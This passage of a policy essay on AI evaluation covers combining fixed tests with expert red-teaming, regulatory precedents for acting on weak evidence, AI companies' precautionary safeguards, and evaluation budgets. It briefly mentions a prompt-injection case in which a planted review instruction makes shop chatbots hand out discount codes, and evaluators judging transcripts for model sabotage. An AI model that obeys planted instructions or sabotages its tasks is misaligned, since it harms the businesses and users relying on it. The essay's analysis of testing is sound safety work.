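- every hint, pressure or closed-off option behind an important result
- a second person's attempt to repeat each important finding from the notes
- any access or interview that the company refused
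- what the company redacted, and whether the conclusions depend on it
- who paid the evaluators, and what other ties they have to the company

Several evaluators have already adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, used it to disclose that it had less time with OpenAI's Astra than the two organizations had agreed. These records fail when filling them in becomes routine, or when the company redacts so much that outsiders can't use them. They can show that a company didn't grant access, but they can't force it to.

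The regulator still needs a rule for combining the two kinds of result. It could let expert findings raise the level of concern set by the core but never lower it. Developers would then know the minimum in advance, and a team couldn't persuade the regulator to disregard a bad score. However, experts also couldn't correct a false alarm in the core, so the regulator would need a separate way to repair or withdraw a faulty task.

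When experts find a serious weakness in one model, the regulator should require temporary safeguards and have evaluators try the same attack on rival models. In the discount-code example, evaluators would plant the same instruction in a review for every shop's chatbot. If the other models fail too, they need the same safeguards; otherwise, the regulator has a defensible reason for treating the first company differently.

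## Deciding before the evidence is complete: precedents and current AI practice

Even a good mix of fixed tests and expert work can leave the main question unanswered when the decision is due. Sometimes a few more months of testing would answer it, but some questions can't be settled by any realistic amount of testing.

### Questions that testing can't settle

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-scientific" to describe questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science can't answer. His main example was low-dose radiation. About 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. An experiment to confirm that increase would need about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence,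 or 195 million at 60%.

Very rare events pose a similar problem. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a reactor's parts and calculate, for example, one catastrophic accident per 10 million reactor-years, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way the reactor could fail. Checking the figure directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only about one accident expected in that time.

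How likely a widely used AI model is to help somebody cause a catastrophe is probably a trans-scientific question, meaning one that science can't answer. A trial can show within months whether the model helps novices grow cells, so that question isn't trans-scientific. Weinberg wanted scientists to answer everything they could fairly quickly and at reasonable expense, and to state openly where their knowledge ended. He wanted the rest to go to politics and to formal hearings where opposing experts face questions. A company misuses the idea if it calls a question unanswerable because it hasn't paid for the study.

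Weinberg also described how engineers cope with uncertainty. An engineer who doesn't know how a new alloy will behave makes the part stronger than it probably needs to be, and the expense of doing so is a reason to get better data. Sometimes engineers can make the question less important, as when the dispute over 170 millirems a year mattered much less once they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of that or less. Adding safeguards to a model that nobody can fully assess is similar.

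In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, described "regulatory science", in which people fill gaps in knowledge for a particular decision. They work to a legal or political timetable and answer to courts and legislators as well as to other scientists, whereas research scientists can leave a question open until the evidence is good. Jasanoff doubted that anyone can draw a neutral line between science and policy, because agencies, companies and their critics each gain from drawing it in a different place.

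### Why the cost of error matters

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. He thought the amount should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

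Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that it arises well before anybody accepts a conclusion. Pathologists who looked at the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours produces more false alarms but misses fewer dangers. AI evaluators make the same choice with ambiguous transcripts. If 10 of 100 transcripts clearly show sabotage and another 15 are unclear, the rate is 10% or 25%, depending on whether the evaluators count the unclear ones as sabotage.

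The usual reply, which Richard Jeffrey made in 1956, is that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. A Cato Institute article on chemical risks quotes a political argument for this, that the public will quickly lose confidence if it suspects that policy has influenced the science. Reporting probabilities also lets one result serve several decisions. For example, a 3% chance of danger may justify adding a cheap filter but not withdrawing the model.

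Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports 3% has accepted that 3% is the right figure, and has made the choices Douglas describes to reach it. Jeffrey's division of labour still seems right for the action threshold discussed earlier, which evaluators have no special authority to set. But evaluators should report the result under both a strict and a lenient counting rule, so that the decision-maker can see how much the evaluators' judgment affected it.

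### Quick estimates of cancer risk in California

Cranor (1995), in *The Social Benefits of Expedited Risk Assessments*, argued that regulators do better to assess many known carcinogens roughly than to assess a few carefully while the rest wait. Cranor, a philosopher, served on the state committee that recommended the quick method he was defending.

The method served Proposition 65, a law California voters passed in 1986. A business must warn people before exposing them to a chemical on the state's list of carcinogens, unless it can show that a lifetime of such exposure adds a cancer risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. To show this, it needs the chemical's potency, meaning how much a given dose raises the risk. According to Cranor's *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65* (2008), the state's scientists used to spend between half a person-year and five person-years on each potency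 estimate.

*Improving the Regulation of Carcinogens by Expediting Cancer Potency Estimation* (Hoover, Zeise and colleagues, 1995) describes how state scientists replaced the lengthy review of each chemical with standard formulas applied to an existing collection of animal studies. This method took one day per chemical.

The quick method let the state issue about 140 estimates together in 1994. Companies could use them to find out whether they needed to warn anybody, which mattered because the fine was $2,500 a day for each person exposed without a warning. For 74 of the chemicals, the state already had a slow estimate, and 86% of the quick ones were within a factor of 7.4 of it. When California and the federal government had each done slow estimates for the same 40 carcinogens, their results differed by even more. (Cranor's footnote equates 7.4 with one unit on a natural-log scale, but one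 unit is a factor of 2.7, so it is unclear which range the 86% describes.)

Cranor reports few problems with California's quick estimates. Companies could appeal if a quick estimate differed from the state's slow one by more than a factor of four, and none did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since a company has no reason to appeal an estimate that is too lenient. The method also requires existing animal studies, and the state issued only eight more estimates in the late 1990s. Cranor concedes that nobody had compared California's reductions in exposure with those of other states.

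He also modelled the costs to society for 400 known carcinogens. In his pessimistic case, the quick method seriously overregulates 60% of them and underregulates 2%, while the slow one overregulates 10% and misses 49%, mostly because they are still waiting. If all these percentages refer to the same 400 chemicals, the quick method is better whenever a missed carcinogen costs more than

(60 − 10) / (49 − 2) = 1.06

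times as much as a serious overregulation. In his optimistic case, where the quick method misses none and overregulates 12.5%, the ratio is only about 0.03. Like the EPA's comparison of fast and slow tests, this assumes that people stay exposed to a chemical while it waits.

### Antibody tests for COVID-19

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead used weak evidence to let products onto the market. On 16 March 2020, it allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, before it had reviewed them.

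Normally in an emergency, a company must show the FDA its data and get an authorization before it sells a test. Under the March 2020 policy, a company selling an antibody test only had to validate its own test, notify the FDA, and state on the test reports that the agency had not reviewed the test and that the test couldn't diagnose a current infection. Only laboratories with certain certificates could use these tests. In May 2020, Shah and Shuren explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that researchers needed the tests to learn how far the virus had spread, and that a wrong result seemed less harmful than it would be in a test for current infection.

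**Benefits.** Researchers could start surveys of past infection early, and Shah and Shuren credit the tests with generating important information. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that information depended on skipping the review.

BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter* reports that the number of commercial manufacturers that had notified the FDA rose from 37 at the end of March to 164 at the end of April. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, describe buyers who mistook a listing on the FDA's website for approval. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it wrongly thought could diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the true figure was close to 20%, so about four in five people who had never had the virus would have tested positive.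 Meanwhile, politicians were describing antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy.

On 4 May, seven weeks after the first policy, the FDA gave manufacturers 10 business days to submit their data and said it would publicly name those that didn't. It also asked for tests to have a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 95%, and the National Cancer Institute began checking tests independently. Even a test that met these thresholds could mislead people. If 50 in 1,000 people have had the virus, a test that just meets them correctly flags 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950.

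By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its list, but West and colleagues note that it never recalled the ones already sold. Jeffrey Shuren, who in May 2020 had defended the March policy as a reasonable balance, now called it "flawed" in an article with his colleague Timothy Stenzel. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* reproduces excerpts in which they write that they would not allow unreviewed tests again, and that the government should be able to evaluate tests independently before an outbreak begins.

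### Drugs approved on early signs

The FDA's accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, is a more orderly arrangement and has lasted much longer.

The FDA normally requires a company to show that a drug helps patients live longer or better. For serious diseases without good treatments, it may instead accept a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, if that outcome is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while patients are already taking the drug.

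*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, received the drugs early and gained an estimated combined 76,164 years of life. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Refusing early access to all 90 would have prevented many useless treatments, but it would also have prevented early use of those three.

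More than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received drugs for uses that later lost approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Confirmatory trials were often late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its planned completion date, in a few cases by more than five years.

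Withdrawing a drug could be slow even after bad results. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug against premature birth, because it reduced deliveries before 37 weeks. After disappointing results in later studies, the agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020. The manufacturer resisted, and the hearing took place two years later, according to WNYC's *FDA pulls the only approved drug for preventing premature birth*. Outside experts voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA ordered it off the market in April 2023.

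There are signs of improvement. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdraw a cancer drug without a proven benefit fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for approvals between 2013 and 2017. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that in 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, companies must now report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw approval faster if they delay.

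Delay may be a sign that a drug is less beneficial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 approvals the FDA eventually made permanent, trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest.

### Safeguards for a provisional decision

The three cases suggest that a decision on weak evidence needs conditions, a date for better evidence and a way to reverse it.

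| Safeguard | California's estimates | Antibody tests, March 2020 | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the permission | Warn people, or show that the risk is below the limit | Self-validation, notice to the FDA, warnings on test reports, certified laboratories only | Serious disease and a plausible surrogate |
| Dated duty to confirm | None | None until 4 May, then 10 business days to submit data | A trial with an agreed date, which companies often missed |
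| Power to reverse | Companies could appeal | The FDA could stop sales, but did not recall tests already sold | Withdrawal, which took over two years for Makena |

The FDA wasn't checking whether companies met the conditions in its antibody policy. Drug approvals had deadlines, but for decades companies lost little by missing them. California could manage without a deadline because a company that disliked an estimate had to warn its customers until it could show that the risk was low, which gave it a reason to produce evidence quickly. A drug company with provisional approval gains from delay because it can sell its product in the meantime.

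This distinction applies to AI. A company that adds safeguards on weak evidence is in the Californian position and has a reason to find out whether it needs them. A company that releases a model on weak evidence is closer to the position of the makers of Makena. In that case, a regulator would need to set a deadline with a penalty. For example, the company could lose permission to sell the model if it hasn't delivered a promised study within six months.

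### What AI companies have treated as enough

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the stricter of two sets of protections. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as having "High" biological capability. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used similar reasoning in its August 2026 statement on the cyber abilities of Astra, described earlier.

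Both companies treated doubt about a model's safety as enough to justify safeguards. Doubt is much easier to establish than danger, and acting on it makes sense when the possible harm is large and safeguards impose a fairly small burden, because the threshold for action should then be low. A company can also protect people without waiting for an uplift study.

Both companies added safeguards in the form of automated classifiers that screen for dangerous biological requests, and Anthropic also made its model weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of such a filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

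Some precautions don't restrict users. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6, for example, took staff time but didn't block any requests. It protected people less than a filter might, because a report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

Precautionary commitments became harder to make as the stakes rose. Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

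The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But leading companies are usually close together, so a pause that requires a large lead may never happen, and Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. The change also took away a fairly clear promise that outsiders could hold the company to. Adding a filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers, while a pause could lose a company its position in the market. The evidence that was enough to justify the filter therefore doesn't show how much would be enough to justify a pause.

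### The evidence dilemma and the burden of precaution

The *International AI Safety Report* describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted early on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but harm may occur while policymakers wait for strong evidence.

Scientists can take decades to agree. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, perhaps 80 years before anything like a consensus emerged. The essay's author takes the risks from AI very seriously but doesn't want governments to drop scientific standards, because the author thinks looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful rules for AI. The author hopes instead for faster research, since AI models now provide plenty of behaviour to study.

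Critics of precaution object that restrictions based on weak tests can burden useful work for no benefit. Average refusal rates understate this burden because it falls mostly on a few people. Suppose biology makes up 2% of requests to a model and accounts for all of the extra 0.38 percentage points of refusals. Then the extra refusals block 19% of biology requests, many of which may come from people developing vaccines or teaching students. A company can reduce the damage by giving researchers a less restricted version once it verifies who they are, though this takes work and the company will wrongly reject some of them.

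The objection is strongest when a precaution has no end date. A company that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger should say what evidence would let it remove them and when it will look for that evidence. Even then, it may not find it. The Massachusetts laboratory trial, for example, couldn't exclude a doubling of novices' success. Requiring proof of safety before removing a safeguard could therefore keep an unnecessary one in place for years. The company could instead set in advance the largest uplift it will tolerate, and ease the restrictions in steps as studies narrow the range of plausible uplift.

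### Where the precedents don't fit AI

A developer can restrict a model on its own servers within hours, much faster than the FDA could remove Makena, but it can't recall weights it has published. Laredo could stop using its faulty tests once it knew about them, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to delete it. Provisional approval therefore makes sense for hosted models but not for publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are still in doubt. A regulator could allow a hosted release on early evidence and require the confirmatory study before the developer publishes the weights. Outside researchers and small companies that depend on open weights would have to wait, which would delay some safety research.

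A cancer drug can stay in use for decades, so a trial that takes four years still helps most of its future patients. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a study of people that takes a year from recruitment to publication may confirm or refute a decision about a product that nobody sells any more. It makes more sense to require a follow-up study of the claim behind the decision, such as "models that score below 60% on this test don't help novices", because later releases will rely on the same claim. A regulator could also refuse provisional approval for a developer's next model until the study of the last one is under way, much as the FDA can now do with drugs.

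A patient with advanced cancer who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk for a chance of benefit and can discuss it with a doctor, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would never have agreed to the risk. Harm from a drug also usually builds up patient by patient, so a monitoring agency can stop it partway. With the worst AI risks, the first clear evidence after release could be the catastrophe itself, and a duty to confirm the initial test results within six months would not help. For those risks, the conditions on release have to provide protection from the first day, even if they are based on a rough test.

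## Dividing effort between the next decision and the science of evaluation

The director of an institute that tests AI models has to divide a fixed budget between tests for the next model and methods that would improve every later test. The director must make this choice without knowing how many later tests there will be.

### What the money buys

Suppose the director expects a new model in two months. Work for the next decision includes running finished test suites, adapting them to the model's tools, paying experts to attack the model, and writing the report. The science of evaluation includes defining concepts such as deception precisely enough to test, measuring how much scores rise with better elicitation, and checking whether cheap tests predict the results of expensive studies. Building a new test suite falls between the two, since the suite may be useful for several models before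 scores approach the maximum.

The UK's AI Security Institute says it tests models before release, informs policymakers, and supports research, including through more than £15 million in grants. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 to maintain its current work. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the money was in the October Budget. The Treasury didn't specify a period for the extra money, but if it were spread evenly over those four years, it would raise the institute's budget by half.

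For comparison, DSIT planned £131 million in 2026/27 for the National Measurement System, which maintains Britain's standards for quantities such as mass and time.

The American testing centre has much less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it has $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

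Grants for outside researchers are smaller. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million British fund that pays up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. Companies and private funders contribute too. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has supported one of the researchers behind HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three cyber tests compared earlier. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a British programme that has more than £27 million for about 60 projects. That programme funds research on making AI act as intended, not evaluation.

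None of these figures separates tests for the next release from work on methods, so outsiders can't tell how any funder has divided its money between them.

### When a method pays for itself

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A test suite costs 1 to build. A new method, such as software that finds broken tasks, costs 1.5 to develop and then saves 0.2 on every later suite. The number of suites needed to recover the cost is

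1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5

so the method pays for itself with the eighth suite. That takes four years at two suites a year, or one year at eight.

The table gives the net saving for different rates of building and different useful lives of the method:

| Suites built per year | Method useful for 1 year | For 2 years | For 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

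An institute can recover the money it spends developing the method and still do much less testing in the first year. With a yearly budget of 2, it could build two suites a year without the method. If it develops the method first, it can afford only half a suite that year. Each later suite costs 0.8, so it then builds 2.5 a year. After four years it has built eight suites, the same number as without the method, but the models released in the first year got only a quarter of the new testing they would otherwise have had.

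A director who expects the most dangerous models within two years should use the two-year column, and should not fund this method if the institute builds two suites a year. If the method takes a year to develop, an institute that builds eight suites a year has only one year left to use it, and the net saving drops from 1.7 to 0.1. If the research has only an even chance of success, the average saving per suite is 0.1, and the method needs 15 suites to break even.

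Developing better methods can be more worthwhile when tests go out of date quickly, because each method gets used on more new tests. Suppose the institute has to keep four risks covered, with one suite for each. If suites last two years, it builds two a year. If they last six months, it builds eight, and a method that has to be used on eight suites to save as much work as it took to develop does so in one year instead of four. The method does have to outlast the suites, as METR's way of calculating time horizons has outlasted its task sets. Software that finds broken multiple-choice questions would be of little use once every suite consisted of agent tasks.

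Four institutes that each build two suites a year build eight in total, so a method they all use saves as much effort within a year as it took to develop. An institute that developed the method alone would need four years to recover that effort from its own suites, and might prefer to wait for another institute to develop it. This is a reason for a joint fund or a government grant. Learning the method also takes effort. If the other three institutes each spend 0.3 on it, the total rises to 2.4, and the four institutes need 12 suites, or 18 months, to recover it.

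Sharing finished suites could save more work than sharing the method. If the four institutes agreed to build a total of two suites a year, they would immediately have six fewer to build each year. But with so few suites, the method would not quickly save as much work as it took to develop, and a flaw in either suite would affect the results in all four countries.

The example counts only savings, so it undervalues methods that make tests more accurate. In the earlier value-of-information example, at a 10% prior, a test with 80% sensitivity was worth nothing and one with 95% sensitivity was worth 7.7 per model. A method that produced this improvement could be a good investment even if it made every suite more expensive.

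### Ngo's four criteria

A director can first drop the proposals that aren't worth funding at all. Richard Ngo's four criteria for a worthwhile evaluation, mentioned earlier as questions for choosing among risks, also work for this:

1. **Evaluators can measure the thing rigorously.** A laboratory test can show whether a model finds a software flaw. It can't show the model's effect on the economy, which depends on how people use it and on much else. Ngo also wants tests to be simple, because every arbitrary choice in the design is another chance to get the result the designer prefers.
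2. **The result is informative at many levels of ability.** A pass-or-fail test is useful only while models are close to the threshold.
3. **The ability is clearly worrying.** Hacking and deception concern many people. In 2024 Ngo thought that automated AI research worried only people who already believed AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. **The result leads to a useful response.** If nobody knows what to do about a bad result, working that out may be more valuable than building the test.

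A set of 40 hacking tasks, from very easy to very hard, with a safeguard tied to each level, would meet all four criteria. Ngo complained that he often saw proposals that met none. He described his post as raising concerns rather than stating firm conclusions, and he still favoured funding talented people to work on evaluations.

His third criterion is dated, because companies now treat automated AI research as a capability that can require safeguards. The criteria also suit individual tests better than research on methods. Research on elicitation, for example, doesn't itself measure any worrying ability, but it could improve the tests for all such abilities.

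The fourth criterion is difficult for the American centre to meet now. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration blocked it, and that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. More accurate tests would not fix that lack of influence. Until somebody has to take its results into account, the centre may do better to develop methods that other institutes can use than to produce another assessment, particularly as it has published no assessments since June.

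### What evaluators, regulators and measurement researchers want

Apollo Research expected in 2024 that people would make high-stakes decisions using whatever evaluations existed at the time, without waiting for better ones. This is a reason to have more tests ready, but Apollo also wanted funding for the science of evaluation. It had tested o1-preview for OpenAI and found it hard to draw clear conclusions or make concrete recommendations. It gave three reasons: defining thresholds and designing tests for them was still a new field, the evidence could be insufficient or hard to interpret even with a clear threshold, and the tests might not have drawn out the model's full abilities. Running more tests of the same kind would have helped with only the second problem, and only partly.

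Regulators depend on researchers for results that they can defend in court, and they need those results now because the duties are already in force. Mougan and colleagues warn that without scientific methods for deciding when a test is proportionate, regulators must rely more on their own value judgments, and may protect the public too little or burden companies too much. They therefore ask everyone who develops an evaluation to document how effective and how burdensome it is compared with the alternatives. This asks little of developers, who usually know what resources their test took, although nobody yet has a good measure of effectiveness.

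In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called for AI policy that is based on evidence and speeds up the production of new evidence. Mougan and colleagues cite this work but object that it leaves open how much testing a regulator may lawfully demand. The two articles are compatible. For example, a law that required companies to publish detailed results would help with the next decision and give researchers data for improving later tests.

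Measurement researchers argue that a fast result is worth little if nobody can say what it measures. The clearest statement of this comes from Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who borrow a four-level framework from political science:

- **Background concept:** everything people might mean by a term.
- **Systematized concept:** an explicit definition, tied to things that somebody can observe.
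- **Instruments:** the questions, graders and scoring rules.
- **Measurements:** the resulting numbers.

They think AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instruments. One of their examples is a test of how much a model repeats its training data. Researchers have to decide whether a copied passage of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts or only one of 50, and whether a translation counts. To use invented numbers, a model might repeat 30-token passages in 4% of its answers and 50-token passages in 1%. Two competent teams could each report a different one of these figures as the model's rate of copying, and it would be unclear whether the model met a 2% limit.

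In reply to the usual objections from people short of time, Wallach and colleagues argue that tests that "kind of work" are no longer good enough, now that people use AI systems in so many real settings. They say that people without the time or money to consult social scientists can use the framework on their own, though consulting is probably wise when the stakes are high. They concede that getting the field to adopt it will take a lot of work.

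In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) are more lenient towards imperfect tests. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is weak evidence that a model reasons as well as a human expert, but reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook algebra problems. They find that Wallach's work, among others, emphasizes whether a test measures its intended concept, and they worry that people who look only at this may conclude that an imperfect test supports no claim at all. They also think building a new evaluation for every claim is unrealistic, given how many benchmarks already exist.

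This advice is useful to a director with a deadline because narrowing a claim takes almost no work. The director can defend "The model failed 30 of our 40 network tasks" without new research. But the decision may depend on the broader claim that the model can't help an attacker, and careful wording doesn't supply the missing evidence for that claim.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) object most directly to speed. They contrast benchmarks built quickly and expected to be obsolete within months with instruments that mature sciences refine over time. Thermometers, for example, improved because people noticed that their readings differed and worked out why. The paper also calls for tests closer to real use, citing a survey which found that by December 2023 less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact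 with it. It calls for funded institutions too, citing the US road safety agency, which monitored cars on the road and had millions of faulty ones recalled.

The groups overlap. Weidinger's co-authors include Wallach, Salaudeen, and employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Concern about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, is also widespread. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 studies containing 730 recommendations for evaluating AI and identified it as a key challenge.

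### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these differences are factual. People who disagree about how soon a new method will save more work than it took to develop predict different values for the 0.2 in the example and different numbers of later suites. No institute seems to have published how much work its suites took before and after it adopted a new method. Anthropic's experience with Petri suggests that a tool can save far more than a fifth of the building time, but that comparison leaves out validation, which is often the slow part.

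AI may also reduce the effort that the methods require. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, call defining concepts mentally demanding and resource-intensive, and they built two AI systems to help with it. If such help halved the effort spent on the method in the example to 0.75, the method would make up for that effort by the fourth suite instead of the eighth. Whether decision-makers give rough results as little weight as they should is also a factual question, and it matters at least as much.

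Other differences are about how much error is acceptable. Two directors could agree that a new suite will miss 20% of dangerous models, yet one might use it next week while the other spent six months improving it. They can't use measurement theory to settle who is right. Wallach and colleagues write that deciding what counts as "sufficiently valid" is one of the trickiest parts of checking validity and has no definitive answers. They say only that the standard should be higher for high-stakes uses. The answer depends on how bad a missed danger would be, how bad a false alarm would be, and what protects the public in the meantime.

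People also disagree about CAISI's role. At a House hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that CAISI should focus on standards, which he considers the strength of its parent institute. Obernolte told the same hearing that the centre's model testing was essential for giving regulators of particular industries a "toolbox". MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports both views. By July Kratsios had moved closer to Obernolte's view, telling lawmakers that testing and evaluation were important work that needed resources. With $10 million a year, however, the centre can't do both standards and testing on a large scale.

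Wallach and colleagues want policymakers, users and the people a system affects to help define what a test measures before engineers build the test. At present, evaluators mostly decide this themselves, often under a deadline. A regulator that wants a say in what counts as "sabotage" would have to get involved well before the testing window opens.

### How rules steer research

Rules influence what researchers build even before anyone enforces them. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, one ground for treating a model as a systemic risk is that it has "high-impact capabilities", which are assessed using benchmarks and other tools. Apollo Research complained in 2024 that nobody had specified these capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests the law would require. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that such a classification may become meaningless and give a false sense of security if the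 benchmarks don't capture the risk.

The Act has also prompted research on evaluation itself. The AI Office's workshops on proportionality led to the article by Mougan and colleagues. Few people would have asked its three research questions without a law that limits how much testing a regulator may demand.

In the United States, Scale AI's DualChem benchmark covers chemistry because the government chose that subject. Federal money also supports work on evaluation methods. A research centre run by Carnegie Mellon University and NIST helped fund *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), as did the bank BNY's AI laboratory. The voluntary testing framework under the June executive order covers only models with strong cyber abilities, so it gives evaluators a reason to build more cyber tests but not tests of, say, manipulation.

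A reporting template can change what researchers measure. Weidinger and colleagues report that more researchers began to break down results by demographic group after Model Cards, a standard form for describing a model, called for it. A rule calling for each test's false-alarm rate might have a similar effect and take regulators little effort.

A rule that names the wrong thing to test, or names it too early, misdirects evaluation research. Researchers work on what gets funded, so a risk that no rule mentions may get no evaluation suite. Apollo's complaint was partly the opposite, that rules were too weak to influence anybody's research. Because most testing was voluntary, few organisations had a reason to pay for evaluations or specialise in building them.

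### Work that serves both aims

Some work helps with the next decision and improves later tests as well, and a director should probably fund it first.

Shared libraries and software are the most developed example. The UK institute's Inspect is a public platform for running evaluations, and Weidinger and colleagues list it with several others, including Stanford's HELM. Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees, even though Anthropic and Microsoft waived theirs, and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Evaluators who can reuse such results don't have to pay for them again. Shared tests can contaminate training data, so a library needs a private part that developers can't train on.

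Human baselines are also useful for more than one decision. In an earlier example, three professionals needed 15 person-weeks to attempt 50 tasks. If evaluators use the results for ten models, that is 1.5 person-weeks of work per model. METR has used its records of how long people take on its tasks to estimate time horizons for dozens of models, and the two outside checks of its method this autumn relied on the same data. But a baseline loses value when models can do nearly all the tasks, or when professionals start to work with AI.

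Evaluators can also collect validation data during a real assessment, when the model, the experts and the tasks are already in place. METR collected such data for a benchmark after the fact by having maintainers review AI-written solutions. An institute could have experts regrade a random 50 of the 1,000 results in each assessment. At 20 minutes per result, this would take about 17 hours of expert time per assessment. After ten assessments, the institute would have 500 double-graded results to measure how its grader's errors change as models improve.

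*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should be required to release the result for each question in a standard form, not just the total. Such data was useful when OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, because the record of which problems a model kept failing helped it decide where engineers should look for faults. For dangerous subjects, evaluators could share the data with other institutes without publishing it.

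OpenAI's new arrangement with outside evaluators includes some work of this kind, because Transluce's project concerns tests for later models. The work will help other developers only if Transluce can publish its methods.
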